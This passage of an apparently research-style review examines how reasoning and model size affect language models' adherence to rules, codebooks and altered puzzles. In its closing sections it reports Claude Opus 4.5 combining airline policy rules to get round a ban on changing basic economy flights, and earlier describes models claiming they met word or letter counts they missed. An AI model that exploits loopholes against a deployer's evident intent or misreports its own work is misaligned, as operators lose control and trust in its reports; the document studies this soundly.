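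Similar results followed in other areas. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), the prompt swapped the names of two built-in Python functions, and larger models were more likely to keep using the names in the usual way. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave physical constants and units new values, for example setting π to 500 and asking for the surface area of the Earth. Larger models used the memorised value more often, and were also more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline to answer. *Code over Words* (2026) reports that larger models also did worse on grid puzzles whose rules contradict how objects normally behave.

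But larger models do not always score worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the eleven prize tasks. On six of the tasks, scores fell as models grew, then rose again for the largest models.

Making a model larger is also different from having it reason longer, and later reasoning models handled the prize tasks fairly well. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of these tasks, varying how long each model reasoned. On Redefine, longer reasoning raised Sonnet 4's accuracy, while the accuracy of the two OpenAI models barely changed. On Resisting Correction, it helped all three. The exception was Memo Trap, in which the model must end a well-known saying with an unexpected word. Both OpenAI models improved on this task, but Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned at length.

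One likely reason that reasoning helps with a redefined π but hurts with infertile rabbits is that the instruction "Redefine π as 462" makes it clear that the change is deliberate. The rabbit puzzle only has an unexpected word in a familiar place, so the model has to infer whether the author meant it. This doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi case, where the model still suspected an error even though the puzzle included an explicit statement of what it was not.

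### Riddles with the trick removed

The most recent models still make this kind of mistake. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 popular riddles and rewrote each so that it had a plain answer. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and nothing needs explaining beyond the length of his stay. Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, and 100 people answered six items each:

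| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average accuracy | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. The drop was largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight of the models, including GPT-5.4, each gave a trick explanation on more than a third of their attempts at the altered riddles, whereas people did so on 11.6% of theirs. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took these riddles at face value much more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counts against the idea that newer versions reinterpret more.

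Extended reasoning can't have caused the errors in this study, because none of the models used it. Memorization probably played a large part. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better the models could recite a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version.

Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models failed to check whether a question's content called for a trick, though it may be rational to look for one because questions in the form of a riddle nearly always have one. The comparison with people strengthens their argument. Many of the altered items hint at a puzzle by ending with a question about how the events are possible, but people who read the same words mostly gave the plain answer.

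### Warnings, and conditions that look like typing errors

If a model departs from a condition because it suspects a mistake, assuring it there is no mistake should help. Jang and colleagues tried three such notes on Qwen3-32B, telling the model that the problem contained no typos and to follow the instructions as given. The best note raised accuracy from 29.6% to about 43% on the altered AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems, without lowering accuracy on the original problems. Even with this note, the model did no better than it had with reasoning switched off and no note.

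Lee and colleagues used a shorter warning: "An unusual condition is given. Do not overinterpret." It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the altered mathematics problems from 56.5% to 67.7%. For the two DeepSeek models, accuracy changed by +3.8 and −0.4 points, too little to distinguish from variation between runs. Lee and colleagues think that a warning at the start has less effect as the reasoning gets longer. Their own method detects sudden changes in the model's internal activity and then inserts a reminder to check that the current direction is "grounded in the text". With the reminders, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved the remainder problem correctly in fewer than half as many tokens. Its accuracy across all the altered problems rose from 48.1% to 54.6%. For Qwen3-4B, however, the warning worked much better than the reminders.

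The form of the rules may also matter. In *Code over Words*, larger models did worse than smaller ones when the rules of the grid puzzles were written in prose, but outperformed them when the rules were written as program code.

Suspecting an error is sometimes reasonable. In another of the altered problems, Sam carries a 2-gallon bucket of milk for 3 miles, and the bucket leaks so that (2/3)^n gallons remain after n miles. The literal answer is 8/27 of a gallon. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 16/27, on the grounds that the formula gives only 1 gallon at the start and so must be missing a factor of 2. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure. A careful student might well have made the same correction, although the bucket could have been half full. Before running their tests, Lee and colleagues removed near-duplicates and problems with unclear answers, keeping only 52 of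 the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. The milk problem remained, so the scores on this set still partly measure how readily a model corrects a question that appears to contain an error.

### From puzzles to codebooks

The council's exclusion rule resembles these altered conditions because it comes without a reason and gives an odd answer for the letter about the broken paving. A reasoning model could treat the rule as a mistake by the researchers, just as the DeepSeek model treated the divisor of 7 as a mistake.

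But this should be less common with a codebook than with an altered puzzle. The council codebook has no famous original for the model to revert to. Readers also expect a codebook to depart from everyday usage, because its purpose is to define terms, so it is closer to "Redefine π as 462" than to the rabbits. And under the council's rule, a letter with a question is never a COMPLAINT "whatever else is in it", which is clearly deliberate wording. If a definition contained a "not" by mistake, however, a model that ignored it would be helping the researchers.

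Results with real codebooks fit this more hopeful view. Reasoning made no measurable difference to GPT 5.4's score with the economists' full codebook, and two models followed the Pakistan codebook's sentence about assassinations even though it was faulty.

Everyday concepts still influence models somewhat. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* measured how closely a model's own idea of a concept matched the definition in an annotation task. Models tended to score higher where the match was closer, with a partial correlation of 0.41, while none of three measures of how well they had memorised the texts was linked to higher scores. This suggests that an unusual definition lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show whether reasoning makes the drop larger.

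Even a large effect of reasoning could be hard to see in a total score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters to the council contain a question but read like complaints, and reasoning lowers accuracy on those letters by 30 points, about as much as it did for Qwen3-32B on the puzzles. The model then gets 15 more letters wrong. If, for unrelated reasons, 50 of the other letters also change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the totals are 65 newly wrong and 50 newly right. The McNemar statistic is 15² / 115, or about 2.0, which is too low to rule out chance. To find the effect, the researchers would have to score those 50 complaint-like letters separately.

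## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

The economists switched reasoning on and off in GPT 5.4 while it worked from a codebook. Most experiments of this kind use simpler rules that a program can check.

### Rules that a program can check

The usual test is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each ask for a piece of writing and add one to three rules. A prompt may ask for two poems of at least 300 words in total, a cover letter that ends with an exact phrase, or an advertisement without commas. A program passes or fails each answer by checks such as counting the words or looking for commas. IFEval uses no reference labels, so wrong labels and vague definitions can't distort the score much.

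A model that breaks a rule may have forgotten it, failed to carry it out, or reinterpreted it. Only reinterpretation fits the explanation under test. Suppose a reasoning model has the council codebook in its prompt and codes the letter about the broken paving as COMPLAINT:

| What went wrong | What the reasoning would contain | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No mention of the exclusion rule when the model chooses a code | Repeating the rule just before the answer |
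| Failed execution | The rule, correctly stated, followed by a slip such as missing the question mark | Checking the finished answer |
| Reinterpretation | A reason to set the rule aside, such as that the question is rhetorical | Saying that the rule is deliberate |

A model may also drop one rule because it seems to conflict with another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, give the example of a request for a detailed technical explanation of quantum computing in no more than 200 words. Their method finds such pairs of rules and adds an instruction that reconciles them, such as putting key details in bullet points. The method led to 39% fewer violations than an ordinary prompt and 27.7% fewer than a prompt to think step by step. If both figures come from the same results, thinking step by step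 had already cut violations by about 16%, whereas the study that started the debate found that it increased them.

### The 2025 findings

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to think step by step about the rules before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models then met fewer of the rules. On ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose rules often depend on one another, all the models did worse. These are some of the IFEval scores:

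| Model | Answering directly | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Scores fell most in models not trained to reason before answering. Switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning mode lowered its score by only 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench.

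Some of the losses may be due to scoring errors. One prompt asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. Claude's haiku had no commas, but its reasoning did, and the answer was marked as a failure. Li and colleagues say their scores are based on the answer, so the check should not have covered the reasoning. It is unclear how often this happened, but reasoning in ordinary English would also break rules about capital letters or the language of the response.

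In another example, the model may have reinterpreted a rule. The prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas. Its last sentence, which contained a comma, told the model to repeat the request above before answering. With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted both instructions but copied the last sentence along with the request, which broke the comma rule. Without reasoning, it left out the last sentence and followed both instructions. Li and colleagues think the model may have treated the repetition as an exception to the comma ban. If so, it narrowed a written rule by reasoning about it, but it may instead have copied the extra sentence by mistake.

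Most of the failures that Li and colleagues describe look more like neglect. A model planned the content and ran past the word limit, or added a helpful translation to an answer that had to be in one language. To explain this, they measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. For the set C of tokens that state the rules, they calculated

constraint attention = (1 / |C|) · Σ a_j

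where a_j is the attention to token j, and they averaged the result over the whole answer. Attention to the rules was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell further in cases where reasoning had led to a violation. Part of the fall is inevitable, because attention always adds up to the same total and the reasoning gives the model more text to spread it over. That alone wouldn't explain why the drop was larger in the failures. The published measurements come from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, however, and a link between low attention and failure doesn't show which caused the other.

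When the models reviewed their reasoning and answers and revised them if necessary, 11 of the 14 scored higher on IFEval than with reasoning alone. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning. This suggests that the models had forgotten rules or failed to carry them out, since a model that had deliberately set a rule aside would have less reason to revise its answer. But on ComplexBench, the same review lowered the scores of 10 models.

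### Training for mathematics

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached one to three rules to each of 420 mathematics problems, such as answering in Chinese or ending with a set phrase. They tested 23 reasoning models. Even the best, Qwen3-14B, met all the rules on only 50.7% of the problems. They also compared three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models from which developers had made them. These are the IFEval scores:

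| Instruction-tuned model | Score | Reasoning model made from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0% | s1-32B | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0% | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1% |

These are real regressions on a fixed task, and they followed training meant to improve reasoning, so they strongly support a link between such training and lower scores. They are little evidence that the models reinterpret the rules, because further training on mathematics or programming can weaken earlier instruction tuning without any reinterpretation.

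The choice of training rewards also matters. When Fu and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5-7B model with rewards for correct mathematics, the number of problems on which it met all the rules fell from 67 to 44. When they added a small reward for marking off its reasoning in the required format, it met all the rules on 61 problems, but its mathematics improved less. The extra reward had little effect on two models that already specialised in mathematics.

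Models followed fewer rules when their reasoning was longer, but they also reason longer on harder problems. Qwen3-32B met all the rules on 73% of the grade-school problems and 18% of the competition problems. Fu and colleagues capped responses at 16,384 tokens, so some answers to hard problems may have failed because they were cut off. In a better test, they kept the problems the same and made a small DeepSeek model reason longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It then met fewer of the rules. Separately, they trained the same model further with different limits on response length. It met all the rules on 80 of the 420 problems when trained with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, and on 60 when trained with a limit of about 8,000.

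The researchers suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the rule and the answer. To test this, they repeated the rule at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all the rules on 249 problems instead of 184, although it solved 26 fewer problems. This is the best evidence for forgetting in these experiments. A reminder might also help by signalling that a rule is serious, but a model is unlikely to have reinterpreted a rule as plain as a ban on commas.

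### Planning rules and exact rules

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, with reasoning on and off. The model and the user's prompt stayed the same, and a program removed the reasoning before scoring. An answer passed only if it met every rule in the prompt. The table shows the largest and smallest changes in each family:

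| Model | Off | On | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |

None of the nine differences is convincing by itself. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop. With reasoning on, it failed about 64 prompts that it had passed with reasoning off, and passed 45 that it had failed, for a McNemar statistic of 3.3. However, all five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with reasoning, while three Hunyuan models did slightly better.

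The small totals hide a pattern. Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of rule into groups according to how reasoning had affected Qwen3, then applied the same groups to Hunyuan:

| Group | Examples | Change for Qwen3 | Change for the four Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Total words, number of times a letter appears | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | No commas, all capitals, an exact final phrase | −8.5 points | −5.3 to −9.6 |
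| Neutral | Required keywords, a title | +0.6 points | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The groups were based on the Qwen3 figures, so those figures were bound to show a contrast. The Hunyuan figures are a fair test, and all four models showed the same split. Reasoning helps when a model has to keep track of something across the whole answer and hurts when one wrong character is enough to fail. Li and colleagues had listed exact endings among the things reasoning helps with, citing a cover letter that Claude ended correctly only when it reasoned. But across the Qwen3 models, reasoning made exact endings worse.

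### Why exact rules suffer

Longer answers are a large part of the reason, because every extra sentence is another chance for a stray comma. With reasoning on, Qwen3's answers were on average 11 to 67 words longer, depending on model size. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20%, the loss on exact rules shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8. That comparison leaves out more than half of the pairs, including those where reasoning changed the length most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from length.

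Forgetting the rules explains less of it. A separate small model scored how closely each stretch of reasoning related to the rule in question. For planning rules, this score barely correlated with success (about 0.02). The 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a failure had the highest average score, so the model had evidently written about the rule before breaking it. For exact rules, the result depended on how Senthil Kumar measured relevance, so it doesn't show whether the models forgot them.

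In two examples, the model tried to follow the rule and reported that it had, but executed it badly. Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of 150 words each and added a note that they totaled 300 words, but they totaled 247. Qwen3-4B had to use the letter "i" fewer than six times in an employee evaluation form. It went through its planned headings letter by letter, made several mistakes, and added a note that the total was 5, but the finished form contained 69.

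Senthil Kumar also tried activation patching. As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Patching copies these numbers from a run that succeeded into a run that failed, one layer at a time, and then has the model write its answer again. If the new answer obeys the rule, the copied numbers apparently contained something the failed run lacked.

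In the run without reasoning, 52% of the 156 failures on exact rules were repaired by at least one patch, compared with 31% of the 59 failures on planning rules in the run with reasoning. Senthil Kumar takes this as a sign that failures on exact rules more often depend on how the model processes the prompt, before it writes any reasoning, while the benefit for planning rules depends more on the reasoning itself.

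This interpretation has a problem, because Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so the numbers for one token can't depend on anything that comes after it. The two prompts, as the paper prints them, are identical except for an empty block of reasoning at the end, which tells the model to skip that step. The copied numbers should therefore be the same as those they replaced, apart from rounding errors. This would also explain why the repair rate hardly depended on which part of the layer Senthil Kumar patched. If so, the experiment measured how often a tiny disturbance turns a failure into a pass. Failures on exact rules would then have been near misses more often, as one would expect when a single comma can decide the result.

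### Several rules at once

By late 2026, the leading models scored nearly perfectly on IFEval. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test of 1,245 conversations with one to three rules each. The user states the rules at different points, and the final answer must obey all of them. For every task, a strong model had obeyed all the rules in at least one of eight attempts, which excludes most impossible combinations.

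Xu and colleagues varied reasoning on three models, and all three did better with more of it. Switching it on raised the share of tasks passed by 12 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B, to 28.0%, and by about 15 for Qwen3.5 27B, to 37.6%. GPT-OSS 120B passed 12.7% of tasks at low reasoning effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. With this many tasks, the gains are far too large to be due to chance. Qwen's randomness settings differed a little between the two modes, because Xu and colleagues followed the developer's recommendation for each, but that is unlikely to account for gains of 12 to 15 points.

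Models showed no sign of forgetting rules over conversations of four to ten user turns. They were as likely to obey a rule given in the opening request as one given just before the final answer. However, eight of the 14 models in this comparison ran without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't test whether a long stretch of reasoning makes a model forget a rule.

The models had difficulty meeting several rules together. On average, they passed 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while their chance of meeting any single rule stayed about the same. One task required each sentence of a poem to begin with the last word of the sentence before. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", which failed. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model slipped or thought the compound was close enough and made a better poem.

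Newer Qwen models did better even with reasoning switched off. Qwen3 32B passed 11.9% of the tasks, Qwen3.5 27B passed 22.2% and Qwen3.6 27B passed 28.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran with reasoning, passed 26.2%, barely more than Sonnet 4.5 at 25.6%.

Results on business tasks are similar. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave models 600 customer queries with detailed instructions about tone, format and subject. GPT-5 committed the fewest violations, 660, compared with 782 for GPT-4.1 and 1,121 for GPT-4o. But reasoning isn't the only difference between those models, and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to GPT-5 without it, at 731. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested both ways, and it committed 1,202 violations without reasoning and 1,094 with it. Claude Sonnet 4 also counted the violations, so its own result may be biased, but this shouldn't affect the comparison between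 the two Gemini settings much.

Training for better reasoning can also raise adherence, if the reasoning is about the instructions. In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on rules whose requirements depend on a fact, a sum or a condition that the model must first work out. They rewarded the models for sound reasoning and for obeying the rules. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 73.7% to 86.0% on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows standing instructions throughout a conversation. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always cause the losses that Fu and colleagues measured. But the training also rewarded adherence directly, so the result doesn't show that better reasoning alone raises it.

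### Why the studies disagree, and what carries over to coding

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of model tested. Telling Llama-3-8B to reason lowered its score by 16 points, while models with built-in reasoning lost up to 3.5 points on IFEval or gained slightly. The type of rule matters too. Xu and colleagues' test includes rules that take planning, such as placing a word at an exact position or linking one sentence to the next, and a model has to satisfy several rules at once. These demands likely explain the large gains from reasoning, but this isn't established because Xu and colleagues don't break down the effect by type of rule.

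Settings can also turn a gain from reasoning into a loss. With reasoning on, Xu and colleagues set Qwen3.5 9B to always choose the most likely next token, and it repeated itself until it ran out of space on 73% of the tasks. With the recommended settings, it ran out of space on 2%. Senthil Kumar also had the model always choose the most likely token. If Qwen3 has a milder form of the same weakness, that could explain some of its small losses.

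Reasoning harms compliance with exact rules mainly by making answers longer, which can introduce a stray comma. This can't happen in coding, where the answer is a single code, provided that the scoring program ignores the reasoning. Applying a codebook is closer to following the planning rules, since it requires checking one text against several definitions and exclusions at once. On this evidence, reasoning should more often help than hurt, as long as it doesn't include arguments against the rules.

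These tests are a poor way to find out whether reasoning would lead a model to reinterpret a rule that looks mistaken, because a ban on commas or a rule from COLLIE is unlikely to look mistaken. Only the hotel advertisement and perhaps the poem resemble reinterpretation. The rarity of such cases here shows that reasoning can lower adherence without reinterpretation, but it doesn't show that reinterpretation would be rare with a codebook.

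A codebook may also include instructions for how to reach a code, such as checking the exclusion rules first. Reasoning models often ignore such instructions. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models on rules about the language, format and length of their reasoning, and even the best model followed them less than a quarter of the time. A correct code therefore doesn't prove that the model checked the exclusions first.

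Further training can largely fix this. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) corrected a few tokens at each point where Qwen3-32B's reasoning departed from the instruction, then trained the model on those corrections. Compliance on *ReasonIF* rose from 13% to 97%, while answer accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%. On kinds of instruction that were not in the training, compliance rose from 2% to only 34%. A variant that used a fixed set of corrections reached 68% on those kinds and 87% on the kinds it was trained on.

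## Claude Opus 4.5 and the airline rules

A model has little reason to look for a way round a rule such as a ban on commas. It has more reason with customer service rules, because following them can mean refusing to help someone in trouble. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its new Claude Opus 4.5 had lost points on a customer service test by reading an airline's rules closely enough to find two ways round them.

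### How the airline test works

τ²-bench ("tau squared bench") tests agents, which are language models that act by using software tools. In the airline part, as Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe it, the model plays a customer service worker. It receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Another language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. There are 50 tasks.

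The policy document serves as the codebook, and the final state of the database serves as the label. Every task has an answer key that lists the changes a correct agent would make. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a page of scores that the company keeps up to date, a program makes these changes in a fresh copy of the database after the conversation and compares the result with the agent's database. Some tasks also require the agent to write specific text, such as an amount of money. A task scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

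If the policy forbids what the customer wants, the key lists no changes, so the agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. In one task, the customer asks to cancel a ticket in basic economy, the cheapest class. The policy forbids this because the ticket is uninsured and more than 24 hours old. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run and passed. In another run, it cancelled the ticket, promised a refund of $208 and failed. OpenRouter points out that an agent that refused every request would also pass this task.

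### The two routes

The policy doesn't allow changes to flights booked in basic economy. When a customer asked for such a change, the answer key required a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on Opus 4.5's tests, describes how the model got customers onto new flights anyway:

| Route | Steps | Why each step seemed to be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel and rebook | Cancel the reservation, then book a new one for the dates the customer wants | A cancellation and a new booking are not a "modification" |
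| Upgrade first | Move the customer from basic economy to a higher cabin, then change the flights, then move the customer back down if they wish | Any ticket can change cabin, and tickets outside basic economy can change flights |

Cancelling and rebooking works only if the policy allows the cancellation, which it did not in GPT-4o-mini's task. Upgrading has no such limit, but the customer has to pay the difference in fare.

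Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* includes some of the model's reasoning behind the upgrade. The model first noted that the rule against modifying basic economy flights was clear. It then cited the rule that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It noted that this rule didn't cover the request, because the customer wanted different flights, but combined the two rules to find a solution. The customer could upgrade the cabin first and would then hold a ticket whose flights could be moved by two days. The model wrote, "This would cost more money, but it's a legitimate path within the policy!"

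The database now contained a different cabin and different flights, while the key required an untouched record, so the task scored 0.

Anthropic thinks empathy drove this behaviour. When a customer needed to rebook after a death in the family, the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is heartbreaking". Empathy may not have caused its decision, though. The model's account of the rules is easier to trust, because the bookings that followed match it step by step.

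### A tie that the corrections broke

Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline test and ran three of its models on both:

| Model | Original test | Corrected test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

There was no regression. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.1, the previous model in its line, by seven points on the original test and matched Sonnet 4.5. But the original test hid most of its lead over Sonnet 4.5, which was ten points on the corrected one, or about five tasks out of 50. (A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. That would put it about one task behind Sonnet 4.5, which is still a tie for practical purposes.)

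The loopholes can't account for all of Opus 4.5's 17.7-point gain, because the corrections also fixed unrelated errors. If Opus 4.1 never used the loopholes, its 14.9-point gain came from the other fixes, which leaves about three points of Opus 4.5's gain to attribute to the loopholes. The same calculation with Sonnet 4.5 leaves about ten. Neither figure is reliable, because the other fixes may have helped some models more than others. Anthropic doesn't report how often each model used the loopholes. It also doesn't explain whether the corrected version accepts the two routes or rewrites the policy to rule them out.

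The airline tasks also contained many unrelated errors. Amazon researchers Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the tasks by hand and estimated in *SABER* that mistakes in them limited scores to about 70%. One answer key included a $150 payment to a customer for a delayed flight, although the policy allows such a payment only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. Another included a charge for two bags that should have been free. In 31 of the 50 tasks, the instructions for the simulated customer lacked necessary detail. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for agents leaves out 24 of the 50 tasks because of faults like these (*Benchmark*). With a ceiling near 70%, Opus 4.5 could hardly have outscored Sonnet 4.5 on the original test even if it had refused every change to a basic economy flight.

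Faults of this kind can change the order of models as well as compress their scores. Cuadron and colleagues ran three reasoning models on the original tasks and on their own corrected set, three times each:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 came last on the original tasks and first on the corrected ones. Its margin over Sonnet 4 is only three or four tasks, but its gain of 33.6 points is far more than chance would produce. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, an older leaderboard, uses the uncorrected tasks, so its rankings are hard to interpret. GPT-5's best result there is 48%, compared with 56% for o4-mini, which OpenAI released four months earlier. Each figure comes from a single run, so the four-task gap may be due to chance, and the faulty keys are another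 likely cause.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Anthropic's two documents describe the same behaviour differently. The announcement calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the test marked it as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it. The system card calls the two routes loopholes that conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy, and describes a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. The announcement also says that in other settings a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, or satisfying a rule or a score in a way its designers did not intend.

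The AI commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, agrees with the announcement. He calls the behaviour "munchkining rather than reward hacking", using a role-playing game term for fully exploiting the rules. He would expect a human agent to do the same, and says airline staff have done it for him. He thinks the model should obey the spirit of the rules if told to, and that an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule. When he put the question to several models, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all answered in the airline's favour. Opus 4.5 answered that the decision was hard but leaned towards helping the customer.

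On the third reading, the model did what the airline had tried to prevent. A ban on changing flights has no effect if every customer who asks for a change gets one through a workaround, and a company that deploys an agent expects it to understand this. The model's reasoning partly supports this reading, since it included the point that the cabin rule was for customers who were keeping their flights.

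These readings differ partly because the policy doesn't give the reason for the ban, and the airline is fictional, so nobody can ask it. Suppose the airline sells inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who want flexibility pay more. A customer who upgrades and then changes flights has paid for flexibility, as the airline intended. But if the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy and refunds the difference, the customer gets that flexibility for free, which defeats the purpose of the ban. If the airline instead wants basic economy passengers to stay on their original flights whatever they pay, even upgrading without moving back defeats the purpose.

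The benchmark is inconsistent about this. In their list of corrections, Cuadron and colleagues write that the policy for one task requires an upgrade from basic economy to economy before a change of flight, the same route for which Opus 4.5 lost points elsewhere. Their only objection to the original key was that it accepted just one order of steps. In their corrected key for another task, the agent upgrades a ticket to business class so that the customer can cancel it. Cancelling and rebooking is also the expected answer in some tasks. Anyone who had seen all the keys could fairly conclude that the airline allows such routes. By the test that Tai and Li apply to codebooks, this would count largely as a fault in the written rules.

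Opus 4.5 kept to the wording of the airline's rules and missed or discounted what the airline probably meant. This is nearly the opposite of the reinterpretation that would make the paving letter a COMPLAINT.

The same thing could happen in the council study. Suppose the researchers want to count how often coders change their minds, so they forbid coders to alter a submitted code and ask them to report second thoughts separately. The codebook also lets coders delete an entry and resubmit it if they opened the wrong letter. A coder who regrets a code could lie about opening the wrong letter, delete the entry, and submit a new one. But if the codebook allows deletion for any reason, the coder can replace the code without lying or breaking a written rule, and the researchers' count will still be wrong.

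The case is good evidence that the loopholes lowered Opus 4.5's score, because Anthropic states this outright. It gives little evidence that better reasoning made the loopholes more frequent. The model's reasoning shows that finding the upgrade took several steps of careful reading, which a weaker model might not have managed. But Anthropic does not compare Opus 4.5 with its reasoning on and off, or count the same moves in older models, so the link to better reasoning is plausible but not established by the published results.

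### Stating the purpose

The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic rewrote the policy to explain that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, not only a direct one. Anthropic recommends that companies write their policies precisely enough to close such gaps, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it.

This result is evidence against the idea that the model would help the customer whatever the rules were. It also suggests that the model understood how to follow a policy, since a change of wording was enough to change its behavior. However, Anthropic does not publish the exact text or the rates before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

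The rewrite also changed two things at once, stating the rule's purpose and widening the rule to cover every route. A model that followed only the wording would have stopped as well, because the wider rule bans both routes. To find out whether stating the purpose has an effect on its own, researchers would need to add the purpose to the policy without widening the ban.

Giving the reason for a rule in a codebook seems worthwhile but could backfire. The council researchers might add, "The council must reply to every question, and this code counts the replies it owes." A model would then have less cause to treat the exclusion rule as a mistake. But it might also reason that nobody expects a reply to a rhetorical question, and code the paving letter as a COMPLAINT more confidently than before. The researchers would do better to also add, "Use REQUEST even if the question seems rhetorical." No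 study has tested this pair of sentences. Assuring Qwen3-32B that the altered mathematics problems contained no mistakes only partly solved the problem, so a codebook that gives the reason for a rule should still state the rule exactly.

### The benchmark since then

Anthropic advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies, and sent its corrections to Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces the next edition, reports that the company has since revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the fixes came from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic.

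Published scores for the "airline" test may therefore refer to different tasks. Comparing Opus 4.5's score on the original version (70.1%) with Opus 4.1's on Anthropic's corrected version (77.9%) would falsely suggest a regression of nearly eight points. Scores also depend on which model plays the simulated customer, as OpenRouter warns. OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Anthropic used Opus 4.1 with extra instructions to avoid its known mistakes.

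Sierra now expects models to be able to provide reliable customer service. In its *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, the model has to build the service agent itself from a company's records. The best model working alone, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the tasks.

The airline test is still in use, but it no longer separates the leading models. In late November 2026, GPT-5.1, then a year old, had the top score on OpenRouter's board, at 80.0%. More than two dozen entries were within four points of it, and many of their scores varied by two or three points from run to run. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to check whether the companies that host a model are running it properly. Ranking below GPT-5.1 on this board doesn't show that a newer model follows rules less well.

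## Written policies and rulebooks on which reasoning was expected to help

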